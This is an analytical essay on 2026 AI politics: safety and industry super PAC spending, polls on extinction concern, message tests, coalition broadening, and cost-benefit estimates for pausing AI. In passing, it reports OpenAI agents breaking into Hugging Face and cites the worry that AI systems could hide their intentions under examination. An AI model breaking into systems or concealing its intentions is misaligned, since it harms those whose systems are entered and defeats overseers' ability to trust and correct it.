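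### Primaries against the left

Voters have to accept or reject a candidate's positions as a whole. Two groups that want similar limits on AI may still support opposing candidates because they disagree about taxes, foreign policy or who is likely to win.

In March 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina faced a Democratic primary challenge from Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. A super PAC led by Carson supported Foushee, who won narrowly, according to Understanding AI. That same month, marchers at Stop the AI Race celebrated Sanders as an ally.

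In San Francisco, Wiener ran against Saikat Chakrabarti for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. Few politicians have done more than Wiener for frontier safety laws, so the safety groups readily supported him. But that meant opposing Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the House sponsor of the data center moratorium. Wiener won the seat in November.

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat to Micah Lasher, who had been the favorite from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters cared about AI. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, as did the Public First network, the electoral arm of Carson's side, to elect him. Leicht puts the money behind Bores at $19 million. He thinks the escalation did harm by leading some other politicians to stay silent on AI, because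 they learned that taking a position could turn their race into an expensive fight about it.

### The November results

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by early November, according to Gage. Safety and populist groups, which the industry usually outspends, accounted for more than half of that, at $44.4 million.

| Network | Who pays or leads | Approach | General-election record |
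|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic gave $40 million; its chief executive and researchers also gave | Support candidates in both parties who favor frontier rules | Democrats won; Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, a teachers' union and a professors' association | Defeat candidates and make AI money toxic | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and a second organizer | Defeat candidates and make Democrats the party that opposes the industry | All six targets lost |
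| Leading the Future | Two venture capitalists, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Support candidates who favor one federal law over state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together defeated all ten candidates they targeted. The often-cited figure of 11 out of 11 counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats.

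The wave could explain nearly all of these results. Gage names nine general-election candidates whom the Public First network supported. All four Democrats won, and all the Republicans lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, one of five. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of those nine candidates, and for nine of the ten whom the populist groups attacked. The money may still have widened some margins, but these results can't show whether it did.

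That guess was also wrong about Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. A swing toward Democrats doesn't explain his loss, so it is the group's best evidence that its spending mattered. But this is only one race, and a sitting congressman can lose for many reasons.

The losses on the Republican side matter more for legislation. Public First supported candidates in both parties because it wants both to take responsibility for AI safety, but it gained allies mainly in the party that already agreed with it. Ricketts could be one of the four Republican senators a frontier bill needs, though Public First will probably have to find the other three among senators it did not help elect.

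The safety and populist networks both oppose Leading the Future, which supported two of the candidates Guardrails Alliance helped to defeat, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. But the networks' long-term plans conflict. Guardrails Alliance told reporters that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic", and Public First's largest donor is an AI company, Anthropic. If Guardrails Alliance succeeds, a candidate in 2028 may find Anthropic's help as embarrassing as OpenAI's. Guardrails Alliance also takes money from AI industry employees, so it will have to persuade voters that a donation from an employee is different from one from a company.

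At least one winner campaigned on both causes. William Lawrence, a Democrat, won the Michigan district that includes Howell Township, where residents had stopped a data center the year before. He ran mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). He replaced the incumbent Tom Barrett, one of the six Republicans on Tomorrow Together's list.

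## Whether a broader coalition wins more public and political support

The 2026 midterms are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, because a Democratic wave explains most of the results. Polls and experiments provide more direct evidence, but campaigners who cite them often conflate how many people dislike AI, how many count extinction among their main worries, and which messages get people to act. Most voters could dislike AI without being willing to do anything about superintelligence or jobs.

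### How many people dislike AI

NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reports that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. More voters had negative feelings about AI (46%) than positive ones (26%).

Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports a narrower gap in an April poll of 1,001 voters, with 54% viewing AI unfavorably and 43% favorably. Nearly everyone in that poll took a side, whereas more than a quarter of NBC's voters were neither positive nor negative. Some people who tell pollsters they dislike AI probably don't feel strongly about it.

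In a mid-March Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Seventy percent thought AI would reduce job opportunities, and 65% opposed a data center in their community.

These numbers are good for anyone campaigning against AI companies, but they don't distinguish people who are angry about their electricity bills from people who expect AI to kill everyone.

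### Where extinction ranks

The best-known ranking of the public's concerns about AI comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Extinction ranked last, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

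In early 2026, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. This worry was common even though it ranked last, with about half as many people concerned about it as about misinformation (84%), privacy (83%) or children's development (79%). The question wasn't specifically about AI.

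The bigger problem for extinction-risk advocates is that people who believe them don't seem to treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both:

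2% ÷ 27% ≈ 7%

About 7% of the people who expected AI to cause extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 6% of voters in general. The figures are too rounded for this difference to be meaningful. Persuading more people that AI will kill everyone might therefore not change many votes, at least if they believe it in the way these voters did.

### After the warnings of September 2026

That poll came before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned on television that AI could kill everyone. Several pollsters asked about the subject again within weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll, summarized in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In the spring,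 Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* had reported that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | February 28–March 2 | 1,004 voters | AI eventually taking control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| Jain | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
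| Blaze Media | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | US adults | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

The question wording changes in every row of the table, so the rows can't be read as a rising trend. Agreeing that future AI "could potentially" threaten survival takes much less conviction than calling extinction likely. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life, and 53% expected more harm, compared with 55% in March. The warnings evidently did not make Americans more hostile to AI in general.

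No pollster seems to have asked the same people, or even the same question, to rank AI worries before and after September, so it is unclear whether extinction moved up the ranking. The closest evidence is a Quinnipiac poll in which 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that concern about jobs was still growing that summer. Most likely, fear of extinction became more common without becoming most people's main complaint, though that is partly a guess.

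Concern about AI may be becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll of September 18–21. An earlier study by Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

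Republicans also worry about AI. In Fox's spring poll they worried more than average about AI taking control, and in Politico's poll 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Still, if the people who have recently become worried are mostly liberals, a left-leaning coalition will recruit them easily but have little to offer the Republican senators whose votes it needs.

### Guardrails are more popular than a pause

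Nearly everyone polled wants some rules for AI. Quinnipiac found that 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement, but there was little agreement about who should regulate it.

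Support falls as poll questions get closer to what extinction-risk advocates want, and it depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Politico found 48% in favor of a pause and 31% against. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

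The 30% is probably the most useful of these figures for predicting what Congress will do, since a milder bill is nearly always available there. None of these questions mentioned a compute limit, a ban on some kinds of research or inspectors in data centers. Age checks on chatbots could satisfy a voter who wants guardrails.

### The case that extinction messages fail

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that direct warnings about extinction mobilize people poorly, so campaigners should begin with harms people can picture. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation. Their reasons are partly psychological: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has experienced anything like a machine takeover. They admit that they infer this from research on other subjects and have no direct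 experimental evidence that it holds for AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point to Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of a California teenager's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. But people search for a news story to get the details, and a warning from scientists doesn't offer many. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence illustrative, which seems right.

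The paper's historical argument is that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. This would be more persuasive if extinction-risk advocates had spent those years trying to build one. For about a decade, their donors mostly paid for work aimed at elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an outside creator to make got 1.6 million. In September 2026, after the paper appeared, tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign in response to a warning about extinction.

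The paper's best evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked people which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, which forced them to choose between themes.

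Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last overall. But extinction ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls extinction the lowest theme across all demographics.

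Some theme has to come last in a test like this, even if the differences are small. If a message about jobs would move 12 people in 100 to write to their representative and a message about extinction would move 10, extinction could still lose most of the comparisons. A movement that used both messages would move between 12 and 22 people, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. The respondents also only predicted what they would do. In separate focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the problem to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

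### Experiments with readers and listeners

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the researchers had people read about AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The Lab's funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, already included plans for tangible actions like this.

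This is better evidence than the American test because it is randomized and includes something people did. But the scores are indexed to the top harm at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, and a small difference can look large. The two studies also disagree about what to say instead. Jobs did best in the American test, which had no environmental message, but came far behind the environment in Britain. The American test did not cover autonomous weapons or corporate power as such, and its nearest themes were weapons of mass destruction and inequality. The Lab's application listed AI warfare among the harms to test, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives no score for it.

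The summary argues that people's behavior shows the same pattern. About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. But these numbers are hard to compare, because marching takes much more time than signing a petition. The one-demand statement against superintelligence has more than 71,000 signatures, though from a much larger pool of people.

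Other tests suggest that extinction messages do badly partly because they are abstract. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to conservative and liberal focus groups, who recorded their reactions on a dial. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

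The researchers also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result fits an earlier message test, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, in which the most compelling story had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was fictional, while the others came from the news. Even Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a 1983 film about nuclear war changed public opinion, and they attribute the change to living memories of bombed cities.

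A longer argument can also persuade a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, listeners' median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least beforehand changed their minds most. But the listeners had chosen to attend, and few voters start with an estimate as high as 50%.

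In the first round of focus groups, people supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that matters more for coalitions than any ranking. The measures included government tests of AI systems for risks, a duty to report incidents, a "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centers. If the result holds in a larger sample, a coalition could win support for some rules on frontier AI without convincing anyone about extinction. The result is weaker evidence of support for a ban, which was not among the six measures.

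One reader who replied to the forum summary considers extinction risk massively overblown and would never join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A broad coalition would gain this reader's help on those harms, but it would also gain a member who thinks extinction warnings are free marketing for AI companies.

### When diverse coalitions persuade legislators

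Legislators respond to organized groups as well as to polls. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions of different kinds of interests were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar ones on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but less likely to succeed on obscure issues. Junk argues that a diverse coalition signals broad support, which policymakers care about more when people are watching, but that its members find it harder to work together.

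The groups in Junk's study chose their own partners, so the pattern may not be entirely due to diversity, and findings from European parliaments may not apply to the US Congress. If they do, the best coalition depends on the stage of the fight. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws drew wide public attention, and a very diverse opposition defeated it. Hardly any voters will follow a debate about who licenses AI auditors, so a few like-minded specialist groups may do better on that issue.

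Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, makes a related argument about American social policy, where advocates for poor people have less money than many other lobbies. Working with unlikely partners helps them because it tells legislators something that the usual advocates could not tell them alone. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that a ban on superintelligence has broad support, and a 70% chance that only the left wants it. A left-wing group would endorse the ban 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. A right-wing group would endorse it 90% of the time in the first case but only 10% in the second. After one endorsement, the senator should put the chance of broad support at

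left-wing group: (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

right-wing group: (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

The number of organizations in a coalition is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Few politicians would have been surprised to see Amnesty International or Extinction Rebellion at Pull the Plug's march in December. Politicians learn much more from seeing Steve Bannon's signature beside Susan Rice's. But signing takes little effort, so a senator who wants to know how much Bannon's followers care about superintelligence will wait to see whether they call the senator's office.

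## Whether coalitions turn extinction-risk goals into general restrictions on AI

Extinction-risk advocates would gain little from more support if that support were for a different goal. Critics, including some who share the fear of extinction, warn that alliances with people who object to chatbots, image generators or data centers in general will lead to restrictions on all AI.

### How to tell whether a demand has broadened

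One way to check whether coalitions broaden the demands of extinction-risk groups is to compare what a group asked for before and after it formed an alliance. The demand has broadened if it covers more AI systems, deals with more harms or would last longer.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate about pausing AI, which can serve as a baseline for extinction-risk goals before coalitions. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help. They roughly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models would stay legal or face a regulator like the one for medicines.

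Restrictions that allies pursue for their own reasons don't count as a broadening of extinction-risk goals. The residents of Howell Township fought a data center because they didn't want it there, and Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium before Senator Bernie Sanders did. Both would presumably have acted the same way even if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

A coalition's demands can address more harms without covering more AI systems. Utah's HB 286 added child protection to frontier safety but still applied only to the largest developers. Allies have less room to lengthen the restrictions, because many extinction-risk advocates wanted an open-ended halt from the start. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, which allies could lengthen only by keeping it in place after AI was safe.

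### Three ways it could happen

The most obvious way a coalition can broaden extinction-risk goals is by combining its members' demands into one list. Each member has a reason to accept the others' demands in exchange for its own, so a group formed to prevent extinction can end up asking for labels on AI-generated content.

A group can also end up restricting harmless systems by choosing a poor proxy for danger. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so laws have to use a measurable proxy. Training compute is a fairly good one for now, because few harmless systems need 10^26 FLOP. Electricity use is worse, since a large data center may be doing ordinary cloud computing, and copyrighted training data is worse still.

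A compute limit may become a general restriction over time even if allies don't push for one. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett 2023) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly 10,000-fold in ten years. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then have to drop to about 10^20 to keep blocking the same abilities, and a single top-end AI chip can perform that much computation in a few days. The estimate is very uncertain and may not apply to other kinds of AI, but it helps explain why MIRI's proposed agreement restricts research as well as large training runs.

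The third way, movement capture, can happen without anyone agreeing to a new demand.

### Why easier causes might take over

Leicht thinks a popular movement about AI safety would be especially easy to capture. He argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge its progress by the demand. If leaders change the demand, some supporters feel betrayed and the movement may split. The Brexit campaign succeeded because people with very different grievances wanted the same thing, but nobody managed to redirect them to another cause afterwards.

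He argues that AI safety advocates have to keep changing their demands because nobody yet knows which rules will work. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would have had an unworkable demand by September 2025. Specialists were then seeking measures such as transparency and whistleblower protections, which are too modest to excite a crowd.

Supporters would also have trouble telling whether they were reducing the risk of extinction, because nobody can measure it. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can move from seatbelts to speed limits and still check their progress by counting road deaths. Some apparent victories may even increase the risk of extinction, for example when a company stops releasing its most powerful models but keeps using them internally.

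Leaders who can't point to a win or explain what to do next will struggle to compete with causes that are easier to understand. Many of their supporters will have joined because they are angry at technology companies or worried about bias or the environment, and Leicht expects the approach of the 2028 elections to favor such populist causes. The movement then becomes "an everything bagel of populist commitments". Meanwhile, legislators can respond to vague public demand for AI regulation with laws that do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

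Part of this argument is out of date. Leicht wrote that the movement had no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU, but a month later the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence. Campaigners can keep that demand while specialists revise the compute limits used to enforce it. The lack of visible progress is still a problem, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the campaign worked or there was never any danger.

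There are some signs of the imbalance that worries Leicht. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind the data center moratorium. It quotes Leicht's warning that environmental and labor groups, which have bigger lobbies and constituencies, will prevail when there are trade-offs. When the bill came out in March 2026, Sanders talked at length about human extinction. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. If Ocasio-Cortez succeeds Sanders as leader of the populist left, it may stop citing extinction in its case against AI.

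### The reply that the anger exists anyway

People who favor joining the populists answer that extinction-risk advocates didn't create the anger and can't stop it. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organized constituencies will shape what it does. McCoy said that if AI safety advocates stay out of politics, their concerns "will be left out".

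The first half of this reply is well supported. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. The Pennsylvania petition with more than 1,800 signatures ended the data center project it opposed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The left has its own reasons to want a moratorium. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes the local campaigns as the diverse working-class coalition that many socialists have always dreamed of.

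It is less clear that taking part in these coalitions gives extinction-risk advocates influence. Their best example is Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. The moratorium bill he introduced the next month quoted warnings about extinction, but its safety condition did not cover training. In September he proposed a ban on superintelligence. He might have done so without the meeting, but in this case a populist adopted MIRI's demand instead of drawing MIRI into his own. MIRI also didn't have to endorse a moratorium on data centers for Sanders to listen.

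Masley worries about advanced AI but often defends data centers against environmental complaints. He thinks the backlash is a good opportunity to invite more people to think seriously about AI, but doubts it will do much for safety by itself.

### The test applied

The table covers the main texts and bills so far, and two campaigns. The last column compares each with what extinction-risk groups had asked for earlier.

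| Text, bill or campaign | Scope | Status | Change from earlier extinction-risk demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Targeted | Proposed only | None (starting point) |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Targeted | Vetoed | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Targeted | Enacted | None |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Targeted | Proposed only | Longer than the letter's six months |
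| Utah's HB 286, 2026 | Targeted | Proposed, died | More harms, same companies |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Partly general | Proposed only | More systems and more harms |
| PauseAI's ban on training with copyrighted material | General | Proposed only | More systems |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data center moratorium, 2026 | General | Proposed only | Mostly the allies' own demand |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Targeted | Proposed only | None |
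| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban, 2026 | Targeted, loosely worded | Proposed only | Possibly more systems |
| National Walkout to Freeze AI, 2026 | General | Appeal only | More harms in the joint appeal |
| Local data center measures, November 2026 | Mostly general | Enacted | Allies' own demand |

The only general restrictions in the table that became law are the local data center measures, which came from people campaigning about their own towns. The frontier AI laws that extinction-risk advocates helped pass stayed targeted, and industry lobbying weakened them.

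The Pro-Human AI Declaration is the clearest case of a campaign against extinction risk broadening its goals. The Future of Life Institute went from one demand to 33 principles in five months, after bringing in unions, churches and conservative groups. PauseAI also broadened its aims by adding a copyright demand, partly to delay AI development, without another group taking control of it.

Two groups kept or returned to a narrow demand after working with broader allies. After marching with Pull the Plug, PauseAI's British branch put extinction in the name of its next march. Stop the AI Race was asking for a treaty to ban superintelligence soon after it joined the walkout appeal.

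So far, the worry is justified for declarations and joint appeals but not for laws. This is only moderately reassuring, because most of these alliances are less than two years old and Congress has not passed any of the federal bills in the table. Capture could also appear first in how an organization's staff spend their time, which a table of published demands would not show.

### Pauses that outlast their purpose

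A coalition that wins a restriction could also broaden it by keeping it in force. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. By this he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

Barnett saw three ways governments could come to block the development of advanced AI. They might ban it openly, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Or they might regulate so strictly that building AI stays legal but hardly anyone can do it, which is roughly how he describes nuclear power in the United States.

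Some moratoriums have ended, including two that Barnett cites, the 1974 voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Singapore also ended its pause on new data centers. But a pause on AI would be harder to lift if companies first had to prove that their systems were safe. Barnett doubted that they could do so within decades, because an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination.

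Allies may not care about the condition for ending a pause. Barnett warned that people afraid for their jobs, or attached to the status quo, could "hijack" one. Someone who supports a pause because AI takes jobs has no reason to end it when researchers solve alignment. Safe AI might even take more jobs, since employers would trust it with more work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicts that a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a general mobilization against AI that stigmatizes superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He offers no data, but the German case fits, since Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement long before Fukushima.

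Barnett also feared what sustaining a pause would require. As training gets cheaper, any country could break the agreement and become enormously rich, much as tax havens profit from undercutting other countries' taxes. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. One reader replied that governments would abandon the pause before accepting such a state, so asking for a pause hardly makes tyranny more likely. That seems right for most governments, but it also makes a very long pause less likely, since the pause would probably collapse without that level of enforcement.

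### What a delay costs

The strongest objection to a long or general pause is that people would die waiting for the benefits of AI. Some critics of PauseAI argue that if a cure for cancer arrives in 15 years instead of five, the people it would have saved in between die because of the delay, and that the same is true of delaying AI. One of these critics would reject a five-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider one that reduced it by 10 points. At least one supporter of a pause replied that a five-year delay would reduce the risk by about 10 points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

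A rough calculation shows where the line between those figures might fall. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that AI could prevent 1% of those deaths and a general restriction delays this by five years:

62 million × 5 × 1% = 3.1 million lives

There are about 8.3 billion people alive, so the restriction breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

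3.1 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

That is about one chance in 2,700. By the same calculation, a reduction of 10 percentage points would be worth 830 million lives, far more than would be lost to the delay, while a reduction of 0.001 points would be worth only 83,000.

The 1% is an assumption, and Bostrom has much higher hopes. He considers a superintelligence that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%.

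How long to wait before building superintelligence depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Under Bostrom's simplest formula, with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice is to build immediately. The model probably overstates the harm of short delays, because it assumes that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, when the actual figure is about 0.75%.

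Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately considers only people who already exist. According to a discussion of the paper, he has since explained that this is not the view he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### When future generations count

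The answer changes enormously if future people matter as much as those alive now. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delays settling nearby galaxies, but he concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of a billion-year future, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a five-year delay would be justified if it reduced the risk by about one chance in 200 million.

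| What counts | Reduction in extinction risk that balances a five-year delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if AI would prevent 1% of deaths | 0.04 percentage points |
| People now alive, if AI would prevent every death | 3.7 points |
| People now alive and ten times as many in the future, at 1% of deaths | 0.003 points |
| All the future people in Bostrom's 2003 argument | 0.0000005 points |
| Anyone, if the restriction doesn't lower the risk | No balance is possible |

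Barnett objects that the 2003 argument relies on doubtful assumptions. It assumes that a second galaxy full of people is worth exactly as much as the first, that present people are replaceable, that the distant future deserves full weight, and that a long delay would not make the eventual civilization any worse. These doubts are reasonable for a delay of ten million years, but they matter much less for a delay of five years. Anyone who gives future people even modest weight gets a threshold well below 0.04 points, as the third row shows.

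For an extinction-risk advocate, the harm from delaying useful AI is therefore a weak objection to a broad alliance. Suppose that a pause covering only frontier training would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 83 million people now alive in expectation. A broader law that also delayed medical AI would save 80 million, after subtracting the deaths caused by the delay. If additional supporters gave the broader law a 10.4% chance of passing, compared with 10% for the narrower pause, campaigning for the broader law would save more lives in expectation.

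### Delay without more safety

That comparison assumes the broader law still includes the part that lowers the risk. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from August 2026, Leicht doubts it would, because the allies want to pause different things. He expects that if unemployment reached 10%, people would demand a halt to the use of AI agents at work, not to the development of better ones. Companies could then use their computing power internally to build stronger models, so the public would lose the benefits of AI and still face the danger.

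Delay doesn't make AI safer either, unless safety researchers use the time to reduce later risks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running existing models from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. If companies make the same advances more slowly, the danger from the advances stays the same, but the world is exposed to the existing models for longer. At a risk of 1% a month, an extra year of exposure carries about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

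Pausing AI development to do safety research could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a scenario that Gan bases on the AI Futures Project's judgments, development at full speed leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the probability can fall to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on guesses about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

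A moratorium on data centers would not require companies to make that switch. Safety research also needs computing power, and a company short of chips might cut that research before the work that keeps it ahead of its rivals. Bostrom also writes that a badly designed pause might produce "safety theater" that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks, or might push development toward less scrupulous companies and countries.

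These failures matter more if future generations are counted. If a five-year delay is worth accepting to reduce extinction risk by one in 200 million, then an increase of the same size is as bad as a five-year delay. An advocate who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument can accept a general restriction that postpones new medicines, but must be very sure that it doesn't also move the most dangerous training to places where it is done less carefully.

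## Why strategists disagree over narrow and broad coalitions

Two people can agree that AI might kill everyone, and that a poorly targeted law could make this more likely, and still give opposite advice about allies. Miller encountered this disagreement when he asked people in AI safety about PauseAI's planned march with Pull the Plug. Some replied that other complaints about AI could multiply support for shared policies, while others considered those complaints a distraction. Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about whether anyone knows which policy would work, whether supporters have to understand the danger, whether experts can win without public pressure, and how much time is left.

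### Does anyone know the right policy?

Leicht warns that a popular movement would get stuck on an outdated demand, a risk that depends on how quickly the technology changes. Leicht's examples of what keeps shifting include how close Chinese models are to the frontier and how companies divide computing power between training and running models. A limit on training runs achieves less if a company can get the same ability by running a smaller model for longer on each problem.

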